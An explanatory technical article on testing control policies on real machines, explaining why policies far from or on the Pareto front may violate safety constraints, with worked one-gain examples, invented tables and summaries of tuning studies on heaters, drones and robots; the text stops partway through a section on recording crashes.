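# Safety constraints when control policies are tested on real systems: why policies far from the Pareto front can violate them, and how to sample safely

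## Testing control policies on a real system

A control policy is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into actions. Room thermostats use control policies, as does the software that balances a drone or moves a robot arm. Most policies have a handful of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that strongly affect how the machine behaves. Engineers have traditionally set these by experience and trial and error, but learning algorithms can take over much of that work. The algorithm proposes values, the machine runs with them for a while, and the measurements guide the next proposal. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies that tuned policies this way directly on hardware, including quadrotors, walking robots, prosthetic knees and particle accelerators.

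A proposed control policy has to run on the machine before anyone can measure how good it is. Many proposed policies perform poorly, and some push the machine past a limit on force, temperature, position or stability.

### A heating controller

In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) worked on an ordinary controller that keeps a room warm with a hot-water radiator. The controller subtracts the measured room temperature from the temperature the occupants want, and uses this error to set how far a valve opens to let hot water into the radiator. The valve opening is the sum of two terms: the current error times the proportional gain, and the error accumulated so far times the integral gain. These two gains are the parameters that determine the policy. High gains tend to warm the room quickly, but overshoot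 the target and keep the valve moving, while low gains can leave people cold in the morning.

A trial, often called an episode or a sample, is one run of one policy on the system for a set time. Rooms respond slowly, so a trial of the heating controller takes a day, and fewer than 150 trials fit in the study's heating season (21 October 2016 to 14 March 2017). Fiducioso and colleagues ran these trials in a detailed simulator with real weather data from the Swiss city of Zug, not in an occupied room.

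Other machines fit the same scheme. A policy has a list of parameters, θ. A trial with θ produces a record of measurements and actions, and the engineer chooses a formula that turns this record into a cost, J(θ). This doesn't require the machine's equations. Two trials with the same θ will usually give slightly different costs, because the weather, the sensor noise or the starting position differs. Stenger and colleagues use a pole balanced on a moving cart as their teaching example. Each trial lasts 30 seconds, and the cart must follow three jumps of its target position. They advise making the trial closely resemble the eventual job. This matters for safety too, since engineers can't learn from a trial about conditions that never occur in it.

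Engineers can calculate parameters from a model instead of running trials, but the textbook model of a heated room is simplified. It computes the next temperature as a weighted sum of the present temperature, the valve opening and a disturbance. Fiducioso and colleagues note that it omits delays in the pipes and the valve, sunshine, heat from people and equipment, neighbouring rooms, and open windows. In their simulated season, gains calculated from this model cut the combined cost by 13% compared with the controller Siemens installs, while gains learned from each day's result cut it by 24% to 32%, depending on the version of the algorithm.

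A better simulator narrows the gap between simulation and the real system but doesn't close it. Friction changes with speed, and parts wear out. A battery under load loses voltage, so a motor delivers less torque than the simulated one. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe many such discrepancies and warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. Running that policy on the robot may then endanger the robot and anyone near it. Optimization makes this problem worse, because a search for the best score will find policies whose performance the simulator overestimates. *Physical AI* (2026) lists overshoot, unexpected slip and jamming as typical symptoms of wrong simulated dynamics, and recommends replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware to find the cause. Simulation is still useful for discarding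 hopeless policies and finding a reasonable starting point, but the last part of the tuning has to happen on the machine.

### Objectives, constraints and the Pareto front

An objective here is a measured quantity that the engineer wants to minimise. The heating study has four: the time the room takes to warm up (the rise time), the overshoot above the target, the amount of valve movement, and the energy used. A safety constraint is a limit that the policy must not cross, even if crossing it would improve the objectives. The safety margin is the difference between the measured quantity and its limit, with the sign chosen so that it is negative when the policy breaks the constraint and zero or positive when the constraint holds.

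The same quantity can be both an objective and a constraint. Fiducioso and colleagues minimize overshoot and also cap it, along with rise time and valve movement. They set the caps so that 97.5% of historical values would pass, so "unsafe" in their study means unusual discomfort or valve wear. The same mathematics would apply to a chemical reactor, where an unsafe temperature could destroy the vessel.

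The table gives invented values for five settings of the heating controller. Energy and rise time are the objectives, and the constraint is an overshoot of at most 1.0 °C.

| Policy | Energy (kWh per day) | Rise time (minutes) | Overshoot (°C) | Safety margin (°C) | Which policy dominates it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |
| B | 8 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| C | 11 | 40 | 1.4 | −0.4 | none |
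| D | 14 | 55 | 2.1 | −1.1 | C |
| E | 12 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.1 | C |

One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B uses less energy than A and warms the room sooner, so B dominates A, and no choice of priorities between the two objectives would justify A. Between B and C there is no such verdict: B is cheaper and C is faster. The Pareto front consists of the objective values of all policies that no other policy dominates, in this case those of B and C. Overshoot plays no part in that calculation. C therefore sits on the front and breaks the limit, while A is well behind the front and has a comfortable margin. (Strike out the unsafe policies and E joins B on what is then the safe Pareto front.)

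Treating overshoot as one more objective for the optimizer to balance does not guarantee a safe policy. As Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, whether the policy is safe then depends on how heavily someone happened to weight safety. An owner who cares mostly about a warm room at seven o'clock would get policy C.

### Three meanings of a safe search

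People who say that a tuning method "handles constraints" may mean any of three things, and the difference decides what happens to the machine.

In constrained optimization, only the final policy has to be safe. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a controller that should follow a moving target with little energy. Without a limit on the tracking error, the best solution would be to set all gains to zero and do nothing. The limit rules out that solution, but policies tested during the search may still exceed it. Such an algorithm may run C and D any number of times, provided it ends with A, B or E.

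A more careful version allows a failure budget, a number of violations that the engineer fixes in advance for the whole search. Crash constraints deal with a related problem, trials that fail or that someone stops too early to yield a usable value for the objective. If a caretaker switches off policy D after twenty minutes because the room is too hot, the algorithm records that D failed but gets no energy figure for the day. It then has to avoid such failures without data on how bad they would have been.

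Safe optimization requires every trial to satisfy every constraint. C and D must never run, even to find out that they are unsafe. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes safe learning, which seeks to exclude violations during exploration, from optimization under unknown constraints, which accepts them. The guarantees of safe learning usually hold with high probability, and only under stated assumptions about the system.

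Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies, of which 16 used safe exploration, 10 used constraints that the search could violate, and 5 used crash constraints. Another 57 used the plain method, which assumes that the machine can run any setting within the chosen range. In those 57 studies, safety depended mostly on the engineer's choice of range.

Two algorithms can finish training with the same reward and the same safety cost after exceeding the safety limit by very different amounts. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, therefore adds a separate measure of violations during training.

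### Limits on each step and limits on a total

A constraint also needs a time scale. A stepwise constraint limits a quantity at each moment of the trial, such as the force a robot arm exerts at every control step. A cumulative constraint limits the total over the trial, such as the energy drawn from a battery. The heating controller's cap on overshoot is stepwise, since even the hottest moment of the day must stay within it, while its cap on valve movement is cumulative, since it limits the total for the day.

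Checking only a total or an average can miss violations of a limit that applies at every moment. Suppose a robot arm may press with at most 10 newtons, and in a trial of 100 steps it presses with 1 newton in 99 steps and 301 newtons in the other. The average is 4 newtons, well under the limit, but the arm has broken the object it was holding. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, avoid this by adding up only the excesses above the threshold, so steps below the threshold cannot offset steps above it.

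Averaging across repeated trials can also hide dangerous individual runs. Much of reinforcement learning constrains a policy's expected total cost, meaning its average over many runs. A policy with a cost of 0 in nine runs and 50 in the tenth averages 5, which meets a limit of 10. Tomashevskiy (2026) notes in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that a driving policy can stay within its expected cost limit and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour, and a single bad manoeuvre is enough to cause a collision. Limiting the expected number of visits to unsafe states, one of the formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has the same weakness, because any limit above zero permits some visits.

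A constraint called "stepwise" does not necessarily bound every reading either. Zuo and colleagues limit the mean cost of an action, and *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) is designed to satisfy its stepwise limits in expectation, so a single noisy reading can exceed the limit in both cases.

Requiring every trial to be safe does not guarantee safety at every moment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy its algorithm runs to be safe, but defines safe as keeping an expected total below a threshold. The paper tests the method on a remote-controlled race car and names limits on individual states as future work. Zuo and colleagues instead set a limit at each step but allow some violations during learning. What "safe throughout learning" means therefore depends on which quantity is limited and over what period.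 If the danger comes from a peak value, a simple remedy is to apply the limit to the worst value recorded during the trial.

### Bayesian optimization and reinforcement learning

Bayesian optimization is the usual method when trials are expensive and the policy has few parameters. It fits a probabilistic model, nearly always a Gaussian process, to the results so far, which gives every untried θ a predicted cost μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ). The model assumes that similar parameters give similar costs, so the uncertainty is small near past trials and grows with distance from them. A second formula then picks the next trial. One of the simplest chooses the θ with the lowest value of μ(θ) − β·σ(θ), where β sets how strongly the formula favours uncertain settings. The machine runs that policy, the result is added to the model, and the cycle repeats. According to Stenger and colleagues, such searches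 typically involve fewer than ten parameters, and a few tens of trials may be enough. The searches stay this small by keeping a controller structure that engineers already trust and adjusting only its free parameters. However, the formula favours settings about which little is known, and nothing in it keeps the search away from dangerous ones.

Reinforcement learning is the broader approach, in which the algorithm learns from rewards what to do in each situation. The policy is often a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable weights, and training it without a model of the system typically takes millions of interactions. *SafeExplorer* (2026) estimates that 8 million simulated steps would take about 111 hours on a robot, and reports 17,723 falls during the preliminary training of a recovery policy for one simulated four-legged body. Training on real machines has to use far fewer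 interactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), the robot began with 50 expert demonstrations and was limited to 7,000 actions, about an hour of interaction. *Data-Driven Precision Control of Soft Helicoid Robots* (2026) describes a soft robot trunk that reached an acceptable error after two hours of training, or at most 720 trials of 10 seconds each. Its designers forced the commands to change smoothly because abrupt movements could have broken the trunk.

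Whichever method proposes the trials, someone must decide which policies the machine may run before anyone knows which are safe. Vignola and colleagues point out that without prior knowledge no policy can count as certified, since even the first trial might be catastrophic. Most methods therefore begin with a policy that the engineer already knows satisfies the constraints, though it may perform very badly. Baumann and colleagues describe a robot arm that should reach a target without hitting an obstacle, for which a policy that barely moves the arm is a good enough start. But running only the starting policy gives the algorithm very little information. Li and colleagues note that a learner restricted to policies already known to be safe may never collect the data it needs to find the good ones.

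## When a policy far from the Pareto front is also unsafe

Once an algorithm moves beyond the starting policy, it needs a way to judge which untried policies are dangerous. It already predicts how each policy will perform on the objectives. If the dangerous policies were always the ones that perform poorly, avoiding policies with poor predicted performance would also keep the machine within its limits, and the algorithm would not need a separate model of safety.

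A policy's performance is a fairly reliable guide to whether it is dangerously unstable, but not to whether it exceeds limits on how hard a machine may work, because many machines perform better when they work harder.

### Instability raises costs and breaks limits

A control loop is unstable when its corrections let deviations grow over time. Suppose a drone that should hover in place swings further past its target with each correction. Because the controller responds to the position error, the motor commands grow too. Tracking error and energy use both get worse, and the drone soon reaches a limit on tilt, speed or position. In the cart-and-pole example of Stenger and colleagues, an unstable setting either produces an extremely large cost or forces someone to stop the trial to protect the hardware.

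In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control problem, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and action, the policy multiplies the state by fixed gains, and the cost adds up squared states and squared actions. *LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods* (2019) proves that this cost rises smoothly to infinity as the gains approach the edge of the stable range, and also as they grow without limit. So all policies whose cost stays below a fixed ceiling keep some minimum distance from instability. *Hidden Star-Convexity in Policy Optimization for Gain-Scheduled LQR* (2026) proves the same for gain-scheduled control, where the gains change with the operating conditions. Part of that proof shows that very high gains always produce a high cost, because the first step of a trial alone adds at least an amount proportional to the square of the gains. This argument requires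 a cost that includes the actions, so it doesn't hold if an engineer scores only the tracking error.

The result also depends on the policy having access to the whole state. When sensors give only noisy, partial measurements, the usual controller keeps an internal state, and the corresponding problem is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian control. *Benign Nonconvex Landscapes in Optimal and Robust Control, Part I* (2023) shows that the cost can then stay finite as controllers approach the edge of stability. In its example, two sequences of controllers approach the same point on that edge, and the cost goes to infinity along one but approaches a constant along the other. At that point, the controller's internal state no longer decays, but no signal passes between it and the machine, so the machine's behaviour doesn't reveal the problem.

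### An example with one gain

A system with a single adjustable number shows where the link between performance and danger holds and where it breaks. It is an illustration, with values that keep the algebra short. The state follows

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), with x(0) = 1.

Without control, any deviation grows by 20% per step. The policy is u(t) = −k·x(t), so the gain k is its only parameter. The objectives are the state cost Σx² and the action cost Σu², summed over all steps. The constraints are |u| ≤ 1 and |x| ≤ 1.5 at every step.

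Putting the policy into the system gives x(t+1) = (1.2 − k)·x(t), so x(t) = (1.2 − k)^t. The deviation shrinks when 1.2 − k is between −1 and 1, which means the system is stable for gains between 0.2 and 2.2. Below 0.2 the action is too weak to cancel the growth, and above 2.2 each correction overshoots zero by more than the previous deviation.

For stable gains, both costs are geometric series:

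Σx² = 1 / (1 − (1.2 − k)²) = 1 / ((k − 0.2)(2.2 − k))

Σu² = k² / ((k − 0.2)(2.2 − k))

The state cost is lowest at k = 1.2, where the state reaches zero in a single step. Setting the derivative of the action cost to zero gives 2.4k = 0.88, so the action cost is lowest at k = 0.367. Between these two gains, raising k lowers the state cost but raises the action cost, so no gain in this range dominates another. Outside the range, both costs rise as k moves farther from it. The Pareto-optimal gains are therefore those from 0.367 to 1.2.

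The safe gains form a different interval, from 0.2 to 1.0. Every stable gain satisfies the state limit, because the state never exceeds its starting value, and every unstable gain eventually violates it. With a stable gain, the first action is the largest and has size k, so the action limit requires k ≤ 1.

| Gain k | State multiplier per step | State cost | Action cost | On the front? | Within the limits? |
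|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | infinite | infinite | no | no, state limit at step 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 10.26 | 0.64 | no | yes |
| 0.367 | 0.83 | 3.27 | 0.44 | yes | yes |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | yes | yes, with no margin on the action |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.22 | yes | no, action limit at the first step |
| 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.10 | 2.47 | no | no, action limit at the first step |
| 2.3 | −1.1 | infinite | infinite | no | no, both limits |

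The gain k = 2.3 performs poorly and is unsafe. Its first action is more than twice the limit. The state then oscillates through −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 and 1.46 to −1.61, passing the state limit at step 5. Both costs grow without bound.

With k = 0.25, the deviation shrinks by only 5% per step. A gain of 0.367 lowers both costs, and reduces the state cost by a factor of three, but the system never comes near a limit with k = 0.25. Starting policies are often like this, far from the Pareto front but safe, as with the policy that barely moves the robot arm.

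The gain k = 1.1 is the reverse case. No other gain improves on both of its costs, but its first action exceeds the limit by 10%. The costs change smoothly as k passes 1, so an algorithm that models only the objectives cannot locate the limit there.

At k = 0.1, the policy doesn't violate the state limit until step 5, when the state rises from 1.46 to 1.61. The first action is a tenth of the action limit, and the actions would stay within that limit until step 25. If the engineer ends each trial after step 4, the five readings show no violation, and the action cost is only 0.08. Every gain with a lower state cost in this short trial uses more action, so k = 0.1 is now on the Pareto front. The unstable policy appears safe and is Pareto-optimal in this trial because the trial is too short for the deviation to build up.

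A limit on state cost would help with some of these cases. If the engineer accepts only gains with a state cost of at most 10, the remaining gains lie between 0.251 and 2.149, and all of them are stable, as the LQR result guarantees. But one of them, k = 2, still commands twice the permitted action.

Distance from the front does not rank the remaining policies by danger either. In the plane of the two costs, k = 0.25 lies nearly seven times as far from the front as k = 1.5, yet k = 0.25 is safe and k = 1.5 exceeds the action limit by half. The factor of seven also depends on how the costs are scaled. Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* that any strictly increasing transformation of an objective leaves the set of Pareto-optimal solutions unchanged. Taking the logarithm of both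 costs is such a transformation, but it reduces the factor from seven to about two. A rule like "never run a policy more than a certain distance from the front" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone has chosen the scale of the costs.

### How much depends on the search range

Policies off the front can be much more likely to be unsafe than those on it, even if the link doesn't always hold. Suppose the algorithm draws gains uniformly at random from 0 to 3. The gains off the front cover a length of 2.17 in that range, and the unsafe ones among them cover 2.0. So about 92% of the policies off the front violate a limit, nearly four times the 24% of those on it.

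Both figures change with the constraints. Without the action limit, only the unstable gains are unsafe, and they account for about 46% of policies off the front and none of those on it.

These percentages also depend on the range of gains searched. An engineer who already knows roughly where the good gains are might search only from 0.2 to 1.2. In that range, all the dominated gains are safe, since they lie between 0.2 and 0.367, but 24% of the Pareto-optimal gains still break the action limit. The Pareto-optimal gains are now the ones more often unsafe, even though the system and its limits are the same. The 92% came mostly from the very high gains that a wide range includes.

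Wide ranges become a serious problem when a policy has several parameters. Suppose there are four independent copies of the system, each with its own gain drawn from 0 to 3. A single gain is safe with probability 0.8/3, or about 27%. All four are safe together with probability 0.27 to the fourth power, about 0.5%, so a random draw would break some limit 199 times in 200. Policies on the front become about as rare. If each loop keeps its own two objectives, a combination is on the front only when all four gains are, which happens in 0.6% of draws. Each of those gains has a 24% chance of breaking the action limit, so about two thirds of the combinations on the front are unsafe, compared with 99.7% of those off it. Knowing that a policy is Pareto-optimal therefore gives much weaker assurance of safety with four loops than with one. Real loops usually influence one another, so these percentages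 won't carry over to a real machine, but each extra parameter that can cause a failure by itself makes a random draw less likely to be safe.

Usable policies can be scarce on a real robot. *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (2018) reports tests on ATRIAS, a two-legged robot that walked around a boom and had to follow a changing target speed. With a five-parameter controller, the robot walked with 10 of 100 random settings. With a nine-parameter controller, it walked with none of 100, and with 3 of 100 after the researchers changed the target to a steady 0.4 metres per second. Some of the failures were due to a broken motion sensor, which left the robot with noisier and slower measurements. In simulation, the robot walked with about 27.5% of random settings for the five-parameter controller and 8% for the nine-parameter one, even on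 the harder, changing speed profile.

Falling and poor performance coincide in this study partly because of how the cost is defined. The cost of a policy that walks is the difference between its speed and the target speed. If a policy falls, its cost is 100 minus the distance it covered before falling, which is much higher than the cost of almost any policy that walks. This definition is sensible when a fall is the main danger, and the danger was real, since parts of the robot often failed between trials, especially with unstable settings. But it also means the study can't serve as independent evidence that poor policies tend to be dangerous.

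Other searches start from ranges that contain fewer unsafe policies. Mishra, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation*, simulated the motor of a robot joint and screened random gains before evaluating them fully. The screen combined a stability formula with a short simulation that checked for large overshoot and for an actuator stuck at its limit. It rejected 11.6% of the gains, whereas 90% or more of random settings failed on ATRIAS. The machines, tasks and tests all differ, so the comparison shows only that there is no typical share of unsafe policies. Engineers have to estimate the share for their own machine and range.

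### Good policies that break limits

High-gain controllers can achieve a low average tracking error and still overshoot the target and violate input limits. A strong initial input shortens the period of large error, which accounts for most of the average. That input, or the brief overshoot after it, adds little to the average but may violate a constraint.

*Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) provides the clearest experimental case. The researchers tuned two position controllers on a small quadrotor, using five-second trials in which the drone had to move one metre sideways. For the first controller, they defined safety by performance alone, counting a setting as unsafe if it performed significantly worse than the starting controller. The cost function included both deviations from the target and the control input. Over 30 trials, the algorithm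 found a fast, smooth response without ever running a setting that performed below this threshold.

The same rule failed on the second controller. Its objective was the root-mean-square position error, with no penalty on control input. The parameters were a damping ratio and a time constant, where a smaller time constant makes the drone track its target more aggressively. Judged by position error, time constants as low as 0.3 counted as safe. But such settings amplify measurement noise, and the researchers abandoned the run after the drone's first serious crash.

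Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute the difference to the two objectives. In the first experiment, the penalty on control input lowered the measured performance of very high gains before they became dangerous. The objective based on position error had no such penalty, so performance kept improving towards the dangerous region and then dropped abruptly at the crash. That drop also violates the smoothness that the algorithm's Gaussian process assumes, so data showing only improvement up to that point give the model no basis for predicting it.

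They added a separate constraint on peak angular velocity, which reflects the danger directly because a quadrotor that oscillates around its target turns quickly back and forth. The cap was 0.5 radians per second. The manoeuvre is hard to fly with a peak below 0.4, so even good flights had a safety margin of about 0.1 or less. With this cap, the algorithm stopped expanding before it reached the aggressive settings. It raised the damping instead, which allowed a slightly shorter time constant and better tracking within the limit.

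On a jumping robot, the best policies were close to the ones that failed. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, tuned four gains of a light four-legged robot to make it jump as high as possible. Higher jumps take more current, and if the motors draw too much, the supply voltage drops, the control boards shut all the motors down, and the robot crashes on landing. Badly tuned gains mostly gave very low jumps, so the danger came from trying to jump higher.

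The search ran for 50 trials, ten of which failed, all at high gains. Between trials 12 and 34 the robot made mostly high jumps, with some failures. The highest jump came at trial 26, with settings close to those that failed. When Marco and colleagues repeated it ten times, the robot rose to 0.784 metres on average, compared with 0.65 metres for the best jump after manual tuning. The peak currents of its eight motors added up to about 104.5 amperes. The algorithm had estimated from the successes and failures that the robot would shut down at about 112.3 amperes, so the best policy ran roughly 7% below the estimated limit. A more cautious limit, set by guesswork, might have excluded it. The study has one objective and so no Pareto front, but the policies at the end of a front where that objective is best also lie close to the limit.

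Mishra and colleagues describe a similar effect in their simulated joint, where an objective that counts only tracking error favours aggressive gains that drive the actuator to its limit. Many actuators clip commands beyond what they can deliver, which can hide an unstable policy. Suppose the actuator in the one-gain example does this at ±1. With k = 2.3, the first action is then −1, and the state drops to 0.2 and stays between −0.48 and 0.48 from then on. The policy violates neither limit, but the state never settles and the actuator reverses at every step of the trial. If a disturbance pushed the state beyond 5, even the full action could not bring it back, because the state's 20% growth per step would exceed 1. Someone who checks only the two limits would pass this policy, so they should also limit how long the actuator may stay at its maximum or how often it may reverse.

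### The safe Pareto front

Since the ordinary front can contain unsafe policies, the engineer needs a front that takes the constraints into account. A policy is safe Pareto-optimal if it satisfies every constraint and is not dominated by any other policy that satisfies them all. The safe Pareto front is the set of objective values these policies achieve. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this definition, but uses "safe Pareto front" for the policies themselves.

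Finding the ordinary front and deleting the unsafe policies from it is not always enough, as an example with three policies shows. A delivery robot has to pass a shelf and must keep at least 0.5 metres away from it. The objectives are time and energy, and the numbers are invented.

| Route | Time (s) | Energy (J) | Closest distance to the shelf (m) | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | no |
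| Middle | 12 | 60 | 0.6 | yes |
| Wide | 15 | 80 | 1.5 | yes |

The near route is the fastest and uses the least energy, so it dominates the other two and is the only one on the ordinary Pareto front. It is also forbidden, and removing it leaves that front empty. The robot still has a good option in the middle route, which beats the wide one on both objectives and is dominated only by the forbidden route. The safe Pareto front therefore consists of the middle route. Li and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, where a policy may be the best of the safe ones even though an unsafe policy dominates it.

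The correct procedure is to discard the policies that break a constraint first, and then compare those that remain. The order also matters when saving results during a tuning run. Software that saves only non-dominated results would have deleted the middle route as soon as it recorded the near one, and a later safety check could not recover it.

Deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary front can miss some safe Pareto-optimal policies, but it never includes a wrong one. As Auger and colleagues note, a policy on the ordinary front that satisfies the constraints is always safe Pareto-optimal too. No policy dominates it, so no safe policy does. Deletion finds the complete safe front exactly when every safe policy off the ordinary front is dominated by another safe policy.

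The one-gain example meets that condition. Its safe gains off the front lie between 0.2 and 0.367, and k = 0.367, which is also safe, dominates them all. Deleting the gains above 1.0 from the ordinary front therefore leaves the correct safe front, from 0.367 to 1.0. If the action limit is tightened from 1 to 0.3, only gains from 0.2 to 0.3 are safe. None of them is on the ordinary front, so deleting the unsafe gains from that front leaves nothing. Both costs fall as k rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the safe front is the single point k = 0.3, which lies exactly on the constraint and has a state cost of 5.26 and an action cost of 0.47.

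*Difficulty Adjustable and Scalable Constrained Multi-objective Test Problem Toolkit* (2016) sorts such effects by how much of the ordinary front remains feasible. In the mildest case, the constrained front is part of the ordinary one, as with the action limit of 1. In another, part of the ordinary front remains, and the constrained front also includes new solutions on the edge of a constraint. The heating controllers in the first section resemble this case, since the safe front contains E as well as B. In the last case, the constraints rule out the entire ordinary front, so every constrained optimum lies on the edge of some constraint, as with the limit of 0.3.

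The toolkit also describes forbidden regions that lie between the policies being searched and the Pareto front. An optimizer working on a computer may jump over these regions. On a real machine, an algorithm that has to extend its knowledge step by step from safe trials may be unable to reach the good policies on the far side.

For some well-behaved problems, we can compute where the new optima lie. Auger and colleagues study convex quadratic objectives, which are shaped like smooth bowls, with a convex safe region. They find the constrained optima by moving each point of the unconstrained Pareto set to the nearest point of the safe region, using a distance based on the objectives' curvature. This moves unsafe points to the boundary and leaves safe points in place. Engineers who tune real machines rarely know the objectives or the boundary this precisely, so later sections cover algorithms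 that learn the safe front from trials.

Optimal policies on the safety boundary have no safety margin. In the one-gain example with the original limit, k = 1.0 is safe if the trial starts at x = 1. If it starts at x = 1.05, the first action of 1.05 breaks the limit, and the largest safe gain falls to 0.95. So a policy at the fast end of the safe front may pass one trial and fail the next under slightly different conditions. An engineer who wants to use that end of the front needs to run repeated trials or set the limit somewhat inside the true one.

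### Checking each constraint against the objectives

Before relying on performance as a sign of safety, an engineer can check whether each constraint improves and worsens with the objectives. In practice, this means checking whether a policy could improve any objective by reducing the safety margin. If it could, the front may contain unsafe policies.

The check has to cover every objective, because a constraint can agree with one and conflict with another. In the one-gain example, the peak action and the action cost rise together along the front, so the action limit agrees with the action cost. But the front also includes gains with a high action cost and a low state cost, and those gains break the action limit. The state limit passes the check, since only gains with infinite costs break it.

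This condition does not hold for the quadrotor's angular velocity, because a shorter time constant improves tracking but also makes the drone turn faster. It does not hold for the jumping robot's current either, because jumping higher takes more current. Nor does it hold for distance from an obstacle when the shortest path runs close to the obstacle, which Berkenkamp and colleagues give as an example of a conflict between performance and safety. The condition can hold for one limit on a machine and not for another. For example, a drone's distance from its hovering point may follow the tracking error closely, while its motor temperature does not.

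If reasoning about the machine leaves doubt, data from trials known to be safe can help. An engineer can plot each trial's safety margin against each objective and look at the best performers. In the one-gain system, for example, cautiously raising k from 0.25 to 0.367 lowers both costs. The margin on the state stays at 0.5, but the margin on the action shrinks from 0.75 to 0.63. The engineer can see this conflict between performance and safety while the policy still uses little more than a third of the permitted action. If the line is extended, the action margin reaches zero at k = 1.

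Such a plot is reliable only if the margin comes from the worst moment of each trial and the trials last long enough for a slow instability to appear. Software may silently leave out crashed trials that have no objective value, so the engineer should mark their parameters by hand. A shrinking margin is good evidence of a conflict, but the plot covers only settings the machine has already run, so a steady margin near the starting policy proves little about gains several times higher.

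If a constraint fails the check, the algorithm needs to measure the constrained quantity separately and predict its margin for each untried policy. If the constraint passes, a ceiling on the cost may be enough protection, provided that the cost includes the control input and the engineer stays within the range and trial length used in the check.

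## Planning the trials and ruling out bad policies beforehand

On a real machine, collecting data to model the safety margin means running policies that might break a limit. Engineers can lower this risk before the first trial by planning fewer trials and removing dangerous policies from the search.

### Every trial adds risk

If each trial has a 2% chance of breaking a limit, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation in n trials is 1 − 0.98^n. This is 40% for 25 trials, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. An algorithm that needs more trials to reach the same result therefore adds risk as well as expense, even if each of its trials is no riskier than another algorithm's.

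The same formula gives a limit of about 0.1% risk per trial if the chance of any violation in 50 trials is to stay below 5%. Real trials aren't fully independent, because a search that has moved into a bad region may stay there for several trials. This makes violations cluster, but their expected number is still the sum of the individual risks. At 2% per trial, that is one violation in 50 trials and four in 200.

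Failed trials also take longer. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) tuned the backflips of a small quadcopter. Successful trials took a median of 25 seconds, and trials that ended in a crash took 75. A typical crash therefore took as long as three successful trials, added wear, and provided very little information.

### When some failures are acceptable

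A search may include failures only if the machine can recover from them, as a cart can after an emergency stop. An overheated chemical reactor may not recover, so a search on one should allow no failures.

*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (2020) tests a larger failure budget on a simulated cart and pole. The algorithm tunes four gains and may fail in up to 15 of 100 trials, where a failure means the cart passes a position limit. Over ten repetitions, it found a better controller than the competing methods. Allowing some failures can help because the best settings may lie close to settings that fail, as with the jumping robot, and a search that avoids every possible failure may never find the best ones.

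An engineer can plan such a budget by adding up the predicted risks. For example, 40 trials with a 5% chance of failure and 10 trials with a 30% chance should produce about five failures. The engineer can reasonably reserve the riskier trials for settings with a large predicted improvement.

The size of constraint violations can matter as much as their number. *VABO* (2021) describes a tuning method for systems in which small, short violations do little harm, such as the vapour-compression cycles used in refrigeration.

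Some researchers accept violations because the alternative requires too much prior knowledge. *SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that needs neither a safe starting policy nor strong assumptions about how the system moves. The algorithm learns a model of the system from real trials and trains the policy on runs generated by that model. It limits how unsafe the worst runs are on average, instead of averaging over all runs. On simulated benchmarks, it reduced both samples and violations by orders of magnitude compared with leading methods.

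Cowen-Rivers and colleagues also point out that an algorithm that avoids unsafe regions stays uncertain about them, so seeking out uncertainty leads it back to those regions. Their exploration rules therefore favour new situations that are still close to existing data.

### How to record a crash

If an algorithm discards crashed trials, its model stays as uncertain about those settings as before, and it may run them again. The simplest remedy is to record the same high cost, such as 100, for every crash. But von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues (2024), in *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints*, explain that this creates a jump in the cost at the edge of the crash region, which a Gaussian process represents badly.

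An invented example shows the damage. The engineer has run settings 1 and 2, which both had a cost of 1, and setting 3, which crashed. The model is a Gaussian process with a prior mean cost of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two settings a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2).

| Setting | Result of the trial | Predicted cost, fixed penalty of 100 | Predicted cost, adaptive penalty |
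|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cost 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | not tried | −14 | 0.7 |
| 2 | cost 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | not tried | 50 | 2.1 |
| 3 | crash | 100 | 3.2 |

With the fixed penalty, the smooth curve has to climb so steeply from setting 2 to setting 3 that it dips far below zero between settings 1 and 2. The algorithm would run its next trial at 1.5, although there is no evidence that this setting is unusually good. It would also avoid 2.5, which might be excellent.

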